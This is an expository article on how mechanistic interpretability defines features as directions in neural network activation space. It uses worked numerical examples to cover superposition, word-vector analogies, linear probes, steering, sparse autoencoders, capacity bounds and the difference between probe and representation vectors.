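# Defining features as directions in activation space and what the definition presupposes

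## Activation vectors and the tools that find directions in them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. They usually do this in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this sentence is in French" or "this noun is plural". Many researchers treat the numbers inside the network as a point in a space and define a feature as a direction in that space. The claim that networks represent features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the phrase popular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

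### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose the incoming numbers are 2 and 1. A neuron with weights 1 and 2 and constant −1 outputs 1×2 + 2×1 − 1 = 3. A second neuron, with weights 3 and −2 and constant 0, outputs 3×2 − 2×1 = 4. The layer's activation vector for this input is the list of these outputs, (3, 4). It can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per number, 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other. A different input gives a different point. Large models have thousands of numbers per layer, so nobody can picture the space, but the arithmetic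 is the same.

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running activation vector for each token. Every layer updates that vector by addition. First, an attention module adds information gathered from other tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons like the two above, adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. For example, if the vector starts as (1, 0), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (2, 2), then the layer ends with (3, 4). The running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the components so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this description to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The description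 is slightly simplified, because transformers also rescale the vector before feeding it to each component, so the size of any one contribution matters only relative to the rest.

### Lengths, angles and projections

The vector a = (3, 4) from before has a norm, or length, of √(9 + 16) = 5, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For a and u = (0.8, 0.6), it is 3×0.8 + 4×0.6 = 4.8. Because u has norm 1, this is how far a extends along u. Multiplying u by 4.8 gives (3.84, 2.88), the projection of a onto u. Subtracting this projection from a leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose dot product with u is zero. Vectors whose dot product is zero are orthogonal, or at right angles.

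Dividing a dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Here the cosine is 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are orthogonal, and −1 that they point opposite ways. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same cosine with u, although their dot products with u differ by a factor of ten. From here on, a direction means a vector considered without regard to its length.

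All the multiples of one vector form a line through the origin. Two vectors that do not lie on the same line generate a plane, which consists of every point that can be reached by scaling the two vectors and adding the results. Lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, are called subspaces. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate the "floor", and the projection of (3, 4, 12) onto the floor is (3, 4, 0). The full vector has norm 13 and its projection has norm 5, so most of the vector lies outside the floor.

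### Directions that match no neuron

Each neuron's direction is its axis. In a layer of two neurons, the first neuron's output is the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 0). But a feature may lie along any direction. Suppose a model adds (0.8, 0.6) to the activation vector when the text is French and (−0.6, 0.8) when the noun is plural. French text with a singular noun gives (0.8, 0.6), English text with a plural noun gives (−0.6, 0.8), and French text with a plural noun gives the sum, (0.2, 1.4). The dot product with (0.8, 0.6) measures whether the text is French. It is 1 in both French cases and 0 in the English one. Neither number in the vector is enough by itself, because both features change both numbers.

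In some activation spaces, nothing encourages features to align with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses word vectors as an example. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to all of them and undone in the weights that come next, the axes change but the model's outputs stay the same. The paper describes such spaces as lacking a privileged basis and includes the residual stream among them. In an MLP, the ReLU acts on each number separately, which makes the axes special and somewhat encourages features to align with neurons. Often they still do not, and researchers find many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

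Superposition is one explanation of such mixed neurons: the network stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be orthogonal to one another, but if any two may have a small cosine, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since a feature that is present also produces a small reading along its neighbours' directions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon have a cosine of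 about 0.31, so one active feature looks like each neighbour being active at roughly a third of the strength. The remaining pairs have negative dot products, which the ReLU can remove. Superposition works here because rare features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because mixed neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

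### The arithmetic of word vectors

The idea that a direction can carry a meaning became famous through word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model learns for individual words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation seemed to differ by about the same offset: "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". They used these offsets to solve analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king − man + woman, which came very close to "queen", and the answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, the method found the right word 39.6% of the time at best, while guessing would succeed in a small fraction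 of 1% of cases.

Scores on analogy questions soon rose. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a larger set of 19,544 questions, usually called the Google analogy test. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reached 75% on it with vectors computed from counts of how often words occur near each other. Linear structure was a design goal of GloVe, whose derivation starts from the requirement that differences between word vectors should encode ratios of co-occurrence probabilities.

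The high scores fell sharply on a more balanced test. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. This comparison is cleaner than the common one with the original 75%, which came from a different training run. Much of the gap comes from the choice of relations. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test are about capitals and their countries, which the method handles well. BATS gives equal weight to relations such as part and whole, synonymy, and word formation ("life" to "lifeless"). Accuracy reached 20% on only three of the ten word-formation relations.

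Some of the successes were also less impressive than they looked, because the standard procedure excludes the three words in the question as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them, and in 93% of cases the point computed by adding the offset was still closest to the third word of the question. For plurals, ignoring the offset and taking the third word's nearest neighbour gave the right answer 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. The offset does help. Across the whole test, in one of Linzen's vector spaces, it scored 60%, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. But a high analogy score is poor evidence that all the pairs share one offset. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) comes to a similar view of encyclopedic relations such as country and capital, attributing the high scores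 of some word vectors there to the geometry of whole categories, which can help even if the individual pairs do not match up.

Vectors can contain the information even when the sum fails. "Queen" is also the name of a band, so the offset from "king" to "queen" contains more than gender. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, therefore learned each relation from many pairs. Averaging the offsets raised GloVe's accuracy on BATS from 28.1% to 34.4%. Their best result, 47.7%, used a different set of word vectors. It combined a classifier trained to recognise the right class of answer with similarity to the word in the question. On word formation, this method raised accuracy with those vectors from 11.2% to 45.6%. Researchers now also use averages and classifiers to look for directions in language models.

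### Probes, mean differences, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activation vectors while leaving the network unchanged. The researcher runs labelled texts through the network, such as French and English sentences, and records the activation vector a at one layer for each text. The probe has two parameters, a probe vector w and a constant b. It computes w · a + b and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). With w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3, the activation (3, 4) gives 1.8, or a probability of 0.86 that the text is French, while (1, 1) gives −1.6, or 0.17. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them step by step to make the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher then measures accuracy on texts not used in training. For a numerical property, such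 as sentence length, the researcher drops the logistic function and fits w · a + b to the number directly.

The difference-in-means method also needs two labelled groups but involves no training. It averages the activation vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other. For example, if the French vectors are (3, 4) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 3), and the English vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with mean (1, 0), the difference is (3, 3). Drozd and colleagues computed their average offset for word pairs in the same way. With enough examples, anything that varies independently of the label tends to cancel, leaving whatever differs systematically between the groups. If the French sentences are longer, the vector will mix language with length, so researchers try to match the two groups in everything except the concept of interest.

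Steering changes activations instead of only measuring them. While the model processes a text, the researcher replaces the activation vector a at a chosen layer with a + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the change. All later layers then compute from the altered vector. For example, if a = (3, 4), v = (1, 1) and α = −2, the model continues from (1, 2). The researcher can make the change at one token or at all of them, and then compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the change. The steering vector may be a difference in means, a probe vector or an entry from a learned dictionary, and these can give different directions for the same concept. A change that is too weak has no visible effect and one that is too strong can ruin the output, so researchers find a usable strength by trial and error.

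A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, its dictionary. The encoder computes z = ReLU(W_in a + b_in), a list with one number for each dictionary direction, typically several times longer than a and mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its number in z and adds up the products to get the reconstruction â. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the squared error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the numbers in z. Suppose a = (4, 3) and the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Four times the first plus three times the second equals a, and so does five times the third. The penalty is 7λ for using the first two directions and 5λ for using only the third, so training favours using only the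 third. Researchers usually fix every dictionary direction at norm 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to match, without making z sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

The dictionary's entries have no labels. To interpret one, a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which its number in z is highest and guesses what they have in common. Researchers can then test the guess by steering. In a 2024 case that Lee and colleagues recount, Anthropic researchers found an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its value, the model's answers turned to the bridge.

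## What the statement "a feature is a direction" can mean

Most later work starts from the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own vector in activation space and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. With values x₁, x₂, … and vectors W₁, W₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The French and plural example above follows this rule, with each value either 1 or 0. Each feature's vector Wᵢ is its representation vector.

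The definition covers only the step from feature values to activations. The step from text to feature values can be as complicated as the network can compute, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to be nonlinear almost always. They also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what you count as a feature.

For example, suppose a layer of four neurons processes pictures of coloured shapes. Each neuron outputs 1 for one combination of colour and shape, and 0 otherwise: the first for a red square, the second for a red circle, the third for a green square and the fourth for a green circle. If the features are the four combinations, the representation is linear, and each feature's representation vector is an axis. If the features are colour and shape, the representation is not linear, because no single vector represents the change from red to green. Turning a red square green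 adds (−1, 0, 1, 0) to the activation, while turning a red circle green adds (0, −1, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to it.

Even so, the dot product with (1, 1, 0, 0) is 1 for every red picture and 0 for every green one. Anthropic researchers discussed a similar code in a 2023 post in their Transformer Circuits Thread. They noted that a linear probe would predict "red" from it, but they did not think the code should count as having a "red" feature.

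Researchers can measure the two properties separately. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports both the accuracy of linear probes for each concept and the share of the variance in the activations that a sum of one vector per concept can reproduce. In the four-neuron example, probes for colour and shape are always right, but the best such sum reproduces only two thirds of the variance. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses a score that compares the vector for a change of shape in one colour with the vector for the same change in another. The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and it would be 0 for the four neurons. A score of −1 also counts as a failure, even though the vectors lie on one line. The change from circle to square in one colour would then look like the change from square to circle in the other.

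### Olah's two conditions

Chris Olah, one of the authors of *Toy Models of Superposition*, corrected the definition in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The occasion was *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed to keep the term "linear representation" for linear behaviour, which he described with two conditions:

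- **Composition as addition.** The representation of several features together is the sum of their separate representations.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is present more strongly, its representation gets longer and keeps its direction.

A representation can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional. If the days of the week form a circle, they need a plane, but each day can still have its own direction in that plane, with a longer vector when that day is more strongly present. A representation can also be one-dimensional without meeting both conditions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) discusses features that encode the cosine of an angle as a position along a line. Scaling such a feature changes the value it encodes rather than its intensity. Doubling 0.4 gives the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives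 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

Olah considers linear behaviour the deeper property because interpretability research would have to change much more if it failed. He expects most of that work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multidimensional. But if features do not add and scale, he thinks the field is "back to the drawing board" and would have to reconsider, among other things, how to think about weights.

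If an activation is a sum of feature directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, its dot product with a neuron's weights w is x₁(w · W₁) + x₂(w · W₂) + …. Each unit of x₁ therefore adds w · W₁ to the sum, whatever other features are present, and a researcher can compute this effect from the weights without running the model. In the colour and shape example, "green" has no such fixed effect. For a neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 0, 0, 1), changing a square from red to green lowers the sum by 1, while changing a circle from red to green raises it by 1.

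Addition alone does not explain how a network represents relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that describing activations as sums of feature vectors is incomplete without an account of how networks combine features into more complicated structures. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same sum if dog, man and bite each had a single vector. The sums could differ if the network had separate vectors for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". This satisfies the condition by changing the list of features, as in the colour and shape example.

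Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This follows from the other two conditions for well-separated one-dimensional features, but it might need to be a separate requirement for multidimensional ones. He was unsure how to formalise it and whether it belonged in the definition.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) compares two versions of such a condition. In the weak version, a flat boundary separates the activations of texts that have the feature from those of texts that lack it. In the strong version, a dot product plus a constant must give the feature's value on every text with an error of at most ε. Only the strong version guarantees that later computations can combine features. Suppose the readings for two features lie anywhere between 1 and 10 when the feature is present and between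 −10 and −1 when it is absent. Each reading satisfies the weak version. But if a neuron adds the two readings to detect texts with both features, it gets 2 when both are weakly present and 9 when one reads 10 and the other reads −1. No other weighting of the two readings works either. If present features read about 1 and absent ones about 0, the sum is near 2 only when both are present, so a threshold of 1.5 works.

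### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats this requirement as a separate hypothesis and works out how large a layer has to be to store m features that meet it. The paper defines a feature as a function z from texts to numbers, for example 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. The value depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. Elhage and colleagues had considered a definition this broad and were dissatisfied with it, because it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". This matters less for Garg and colleagues, who take the list of features as given.

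Write f(ℓ) for the activation vector of a text ℓ. Garg and colleagues separate two claims about the list:

- **Linear representation:** there are representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ such that f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ.
- **Linear accessibility:** for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · f(ℓ) differs from zᵢ(ℓ) by less than ε, for every text in a chosen set.

Linear representation restricts how the model writes features into the activation, and linear accessibility restricts how a later layer may read them. Under superposition, a linearly represented feature is not always linearly accessible, although *Toy Models of Superposition* presents accessibility as a benefit of linear representation.

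Some features can be recovered exactly from an activation, but not with dot products. Suppose three features have representation vectors in a plane, each with norm 1 and 120 degrees apart, and at most one feature is present at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin, and its ray and length determine all three values exactly. Dot products cannot recover these values exactly because the three representation vectors add up to zero. For any probe vector b₁, the readings b₁ · a₁, b₁ · a₂ and b₁ · a₃ therefore also add up to zero. To recover the first feature, they would have to be 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so at least one reading is wrong by a third or more.

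### How many neurons each claim requires

Garg and colleagues suppose that at most k of the m features are active (nonzero) in any text, with values between −1 and 1, and ask how many neurons d are enough for a decoder to recover those values from the activation. If the decoder may be nonlinear, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) neurons is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that could have produced the activation.

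If the decoder has to use dot products, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m neurons suffice and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, again up to constants that depend on ε. With or without this restriction, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition is compatible with linear accessibility. However, for a given number of neurons, fewer features can be active at once if the decoder is linear. With a million features, raising k from 10 to 50 multiplies k log(m/k) by 4.3, k² log m by 25, and the lower bound for linear decoding by about 13.

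The square comes from interference. When a probe reads feature i, it gets

bᵢ · f(ℓ) = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features j.

Ideally bᵢ · aᵢ is 1 and all the other dot products are 0, but in superposition the others cannot all be 0. If each is at most μ in size, k active features can add an error of up to kμ to the reading, which happens when their contributions all have the same sign. To keep the error below ε in every case, μ has to be below ε/k, so with five times as many active features, the limit on μ is a fifth as large.

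Smaller overlaps need disproportionately more neurons. If every entry of every representation vector is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, and each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector, then the dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d in size. Making it five times smaller takes 25 times as many neurons. In the proof by Garg and colleagues, slightly more than 4k² ln(m)/ε² neurons are enough for some such choice of vectors to work for all m features. With a million features and an error tolerance of ε = 0.5, that is about 22,000 neurons for k = 10 active features and about 553,000 for k = 50. The second figure is more than half of the million neurons needed to give each feature its own.

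Garg and colleagues show that a cleverer choice of vectors cannot avoid the square. Errors come only from the dot products between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector, so overlap between representation vectors is harmless if the probe vectors avoid it. The proof therefore puts all the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ into a table with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else has high rank. So if d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features must include a pair with a dot product above ε/k in absolute value. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have 2k interfering features. At least k of these push its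 reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k are active together.

Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe does not change the order of this requirement. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and a neuron must give a positive output exactly when its feature is present. If a neuron with an increasing activation function can do this, so can a threshold on the dot product, and Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for thresholds. A ReLU can still help in small arrangements, as with the pentagon earlier. In the example with three features, it changes the dot products with a₁ from 1, −0.5 and −0.5 to the correct 1, 0 and 0.

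The bounds for linear decoding hold for every possible combination of k active features, including the one where all the interference adds up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses a weaker requirement that, for any one set of active features and randomly drawn representation vectors, the readings are accurate with high probability. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of k, and about k log m neurons suffice. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5, no other noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound gives about 1,500 neurons for k = 10 and 7,600 for k = 50. Linear decoding then needs about 5 times as many neurons for 5 times as many active features, which is roughly how nonlinear decoding scales. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise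 notes that average accuracy can behave differently from the uniform error in the theorem by Garg and colleagues.

Features in a trained network are not random either, and some of the interference between them is useful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. When "Christmas" was the only word present, the network reconstructed it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raised the value, and in 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas", interference from other words improved its reconstruction. The network is therefore least accurate when a word appears without the words that usually accompany it. Whether a model needs k or k² neurons depends partly on how much errors in these cases matter.

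The total number of features affects capacity much less. In the same 2024 updates, Olah guessed that Claude represents at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million his team had found with a sparse autoencoder. Going from 13 million to 1.3 billion features raises k² log m by only 28%.

### Separate claims and their tests

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. Some are about the difference between two activations, and others are about a readout, a sum of vectors or a subspace. These objects do not all change in the same way under a change of coordinates. Two of the claims can both be true without either supporting the other. For example, a successful probe for "red" in the four-neuron example does not show whether colour and shape add.

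Lee and colleagues add that such a claim can be tested only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts, with a stated tolerance for error. The table assumes that the researcher has fixed these details in advance. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that information is present in a readable form, but a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output to show that the model uses it.

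| Claim | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensionality | All values of the feature lie along one line. | The values fill a plane or a larger subspace and do not split into independent parts. |
| Composition as addition | The feature adds the same vector whatever else is present. | The vector it adds changes with the other features, as the vector for "green" changes with shape. |
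| Intensity as scaling | A stronger presence lengthens the feature's vector. | A stronger presence turns the vector, or produces the vector of a different value. |
| Linear representation of a list of features | The activation is the sum of the representation vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. | Two texts have the same values for every feature on the list but clearly different activations. |
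| Linear separability | A flat boundary separates texts with the feature from texts without it. | No flat boundary separates the two groups. |
| Linear accessibility | One probe vector gives the feature's value on every text with an error below ε. | Every probe vector is off by ε or more on at least one text. |
| Use by the model | Changing the feature's part of the activation changes the output as a real change in the feature would. | The output stays the same or changes in some other way. |

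## Why probes, steering vectors and dictionaries give different directions for one concept

Garg and colleagues use two features, "cat" and "happy", to show how a feature's representation vector can differ from its probe vector. Suppose a text about a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). These are the two representation vectors. Both have norm 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A happy text about a cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8).

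The dot product with (1, 0) measures "cat" poorly, because a happy text without a cat gets 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.75×0.8 = 0 for "happy", so its dot product is right for all four combinations. It lies about 37 degrees from the cat vector, on the side away from "happy".

The difference in means depends on the texts as well as the model. Suppose 80% of the cat texts are happy and 20% of the other texts are. The cat texts then average (1, 0) + 0.8×(0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 0.64), and the others average 0.2×(0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16). The difference is (1.36, 0.48), which is about 19 degrees from the cat vector, towards "happy", and 56 degrees from the probe vector.

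The probe vector differs from the cat vector because the two representation vectors overlap. The difference in means differs from the cat vector because happy texts are more common among the cat texts than among the others. If happiness were equally common in both groups, the difference in means would be (1, 0), but the probe vector would still be (1, −0.75).

| Vector | Reading of "cat" | Reading of "happy" | Effect of adding the vector |
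|---|---|---|---|
| Representation vector (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 unit of "cat" |
| Probe vector (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.56 units of "cat", −0.94 units of "happy" |
| Difference in means (1.36, 0.48) | 1.36 | 1.2 | 1 unit of "cat", 0.6 units of "happy" |

The last column comes from writing each vector as a sum of the two representation vectors. Adding the vector that best reads out "cat" makes the text much less happy, so it is the worst steering vector of the three.

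Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be nearly orthogonal. In their construction, each feature has its own vector, which is nearly orthogonal to every other feature's. A feature's representation vector is the feature's own vector plus a long vector shared by all features, and its probe vector is the feature's own vector plus a different long shared vector. If the shared vectors are three times as long as the features' own vectors, the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of about 0.1. The probes still work because the two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other.

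A probe vector b can read a feature correctly while pointing in a very different direction from the feature's vector a only if at least one of the two vectors is long. A correct reading means b · a = 1, so the cosine between b and a is 1 divided by the product of their norms. If both norms are close to 1, the vectors must nearly coincide. A long probe vector also amplifies noise. For example, the probe (1, −0.75) has norm 1.25, so random noise in the activation produces an error 25% larger than it would with a probe of norm 1.

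### Correcting for the covariance

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls a vector that extracts a signal from the measurements a "filter" and a vector that describes how the signal appears in them a "pattern". In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second sensor does not pick up the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used the filter as a map of the brain could cut in the wrong place.

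In another of their examples, the averages of two groups of measurements differ by 3 units in the first channel and are equal in the second. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct labels, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

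The classifier gets this advantage by correcting for covariance within each group. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each number in the activation varies around its group's mean and how the numbers vary together. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two group means, the corrected direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the difference between the means along directions in which the activations vary a lot within the groups.

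In the cat example, happiness varies within both groups. If nothing else varies, the correction turns (1.36, 0.48) into the direction of (1, −0.75), which ignores happiness completely. Noise changes the result:

- With independent noise of variance 0.04 in both numbers, the corrected direction is only 20 degrees from the cat vector.
- With variance 0.16, it happens to be exactly the cat vector.
- With much more noise, it approaches the difference in means.

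The best probe depends on how noisy the activations are, even if the features and their representation vectors stay the same. Researchers often penalize large probe weights, which has a similar effect to adding noise to the activations.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied this reasoning to true and false statements. They argued that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth if it overlaps with another feature's direction. Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, takes the difference in means as the candidate truth direction. They multiply this difference by Σ⁻¹ to classify statements from the dataset used to build the probe, and leave it unchanged for other datasets. They also prove that logistic regression finds the direction corrected by Σ⁻¹ if the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and there is enough data.

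Marks and Tegmark's argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of truth. When it doesn't, the difference in means includes that feature too, like "happy" in the cat example. They suspected this in statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", where truth correlates with a close association between the two names. Negation reverses that correlation, so they trained some probes on both statements and their negations. The same remedy works for the cat vector. If a researcher adds an equally large set of texts in which 20% of the cat texts and 80% of the others are happy, the difference in means over all the texts is (1, 0).

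Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying the covariance matrix of all the data by the filter and dividing by the variance of the filter's readings. For the cat probe, this gives the difference in means, (1.36, 0.48), rather than the cat vector, because the result also includes everything else in the activation that is correlated with "cat". Converting the probe vectors for "cat" and "happy" together gives the correct representation vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). So the conversion recovers the representation vector only if the researcher already knows which correlated features to include.

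Some work on truth still treats the direction a probe reads as the feature itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a flat boundary separates the activations of true and false statements, and equates the "truth direction" with the vector perpendicular to that boundary. This is a probe vector, so it can change when other features of the statements change, even if the model still represents truth the same way.

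### Displacements and readouts

The angle between the cat vector and its probe vector also depends on the coordinates. If you double the second number in every activation vector and halve the next layer's weights on that number, the model's outputs stay the same. But "happy" now adds (0.6, 1.6), so the probe vector for "cat" has to become (1, −0.375) to stay perpendicular to it. The angle between the probe vector and the cat vector falls from 37 to 21 degrees.

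Yao and colleagues explain the different directions by distinguishing displacements from readouts. A displacement is a difference between two activations, such as a representation vector or a difference in means. A readout is a rule that turns an activation into a number, such as a probe. The two change in opposite ways when the coordinates change, just as switching from kilometres to metres turns a distance of 2 into 2,000 but a price of 3 per kilometre into 0.003 per metre. If activations change from a to Aa, where A is an invertible matrix, a displacement v becomes Av and a readout w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. This keeps the reading w · a the same.

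A probe vector and an activation are lists of numbers of the same length, so a researcher can add one to the other in software. But this treats the probe vector, which is a readout, as a displacement. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning readouts into displacements that is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that turns every readout into zero. To be consistent, a useful rule needs an inner product, which is a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. With the ordinary dot product, the rule is consistent under rotations and reflections, and if only directions matter, also under multiplying all activations by the same number.

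If you choose coordinates in which "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0, 1), the probe vector for "cat" is also (1, 0). The difference in means becomes (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from (1, 0). A change of coordinates can therefore remove the gap caused by overlap between the features, but not the gap caused by their correlation in the texts.

A cosine between a probe vector and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only relative to an inner product. Steering with the probe vector also requires choosing a length. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful (discussed by Yao and colleagues), compares probe vectors and differences in means as steering vectors, and scales each one by how widely the activations vary along it. This makes the size of the change independent of the probe vector's arbitrary length, but the direction still depends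 on the inner product.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model comes with particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. But they argue that a researcher must show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. They also point to parts of the model where angles cannot affect its behaviour. An attention module compares two kinds of vectors, queries and keys, by their dot product. In the standard design, you can double one entry of every query and halve the same entry of every key without changing any output, even though this changes the angles between keys. This particular rescaling does not affect the residual stream, where researchers find most of their probe and steering vectors.

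### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) proposed an inner product that makes readouts and displacements match. The inner product is derived from the last step of a language model, which gives every possible next word y a score λ · γ(y). Here λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector, a list of weights. The score of "queen" minus the score of "king" is λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a readout for gender.

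*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the construction, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from each γ(y) and multiplies the result by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This operation, called whitening, makes the vectors vary equally in all directions. If the activations are multiplied by the inverse matrix, the differences between scores stay the same, and a concept's readout and steering vector are the same vector.

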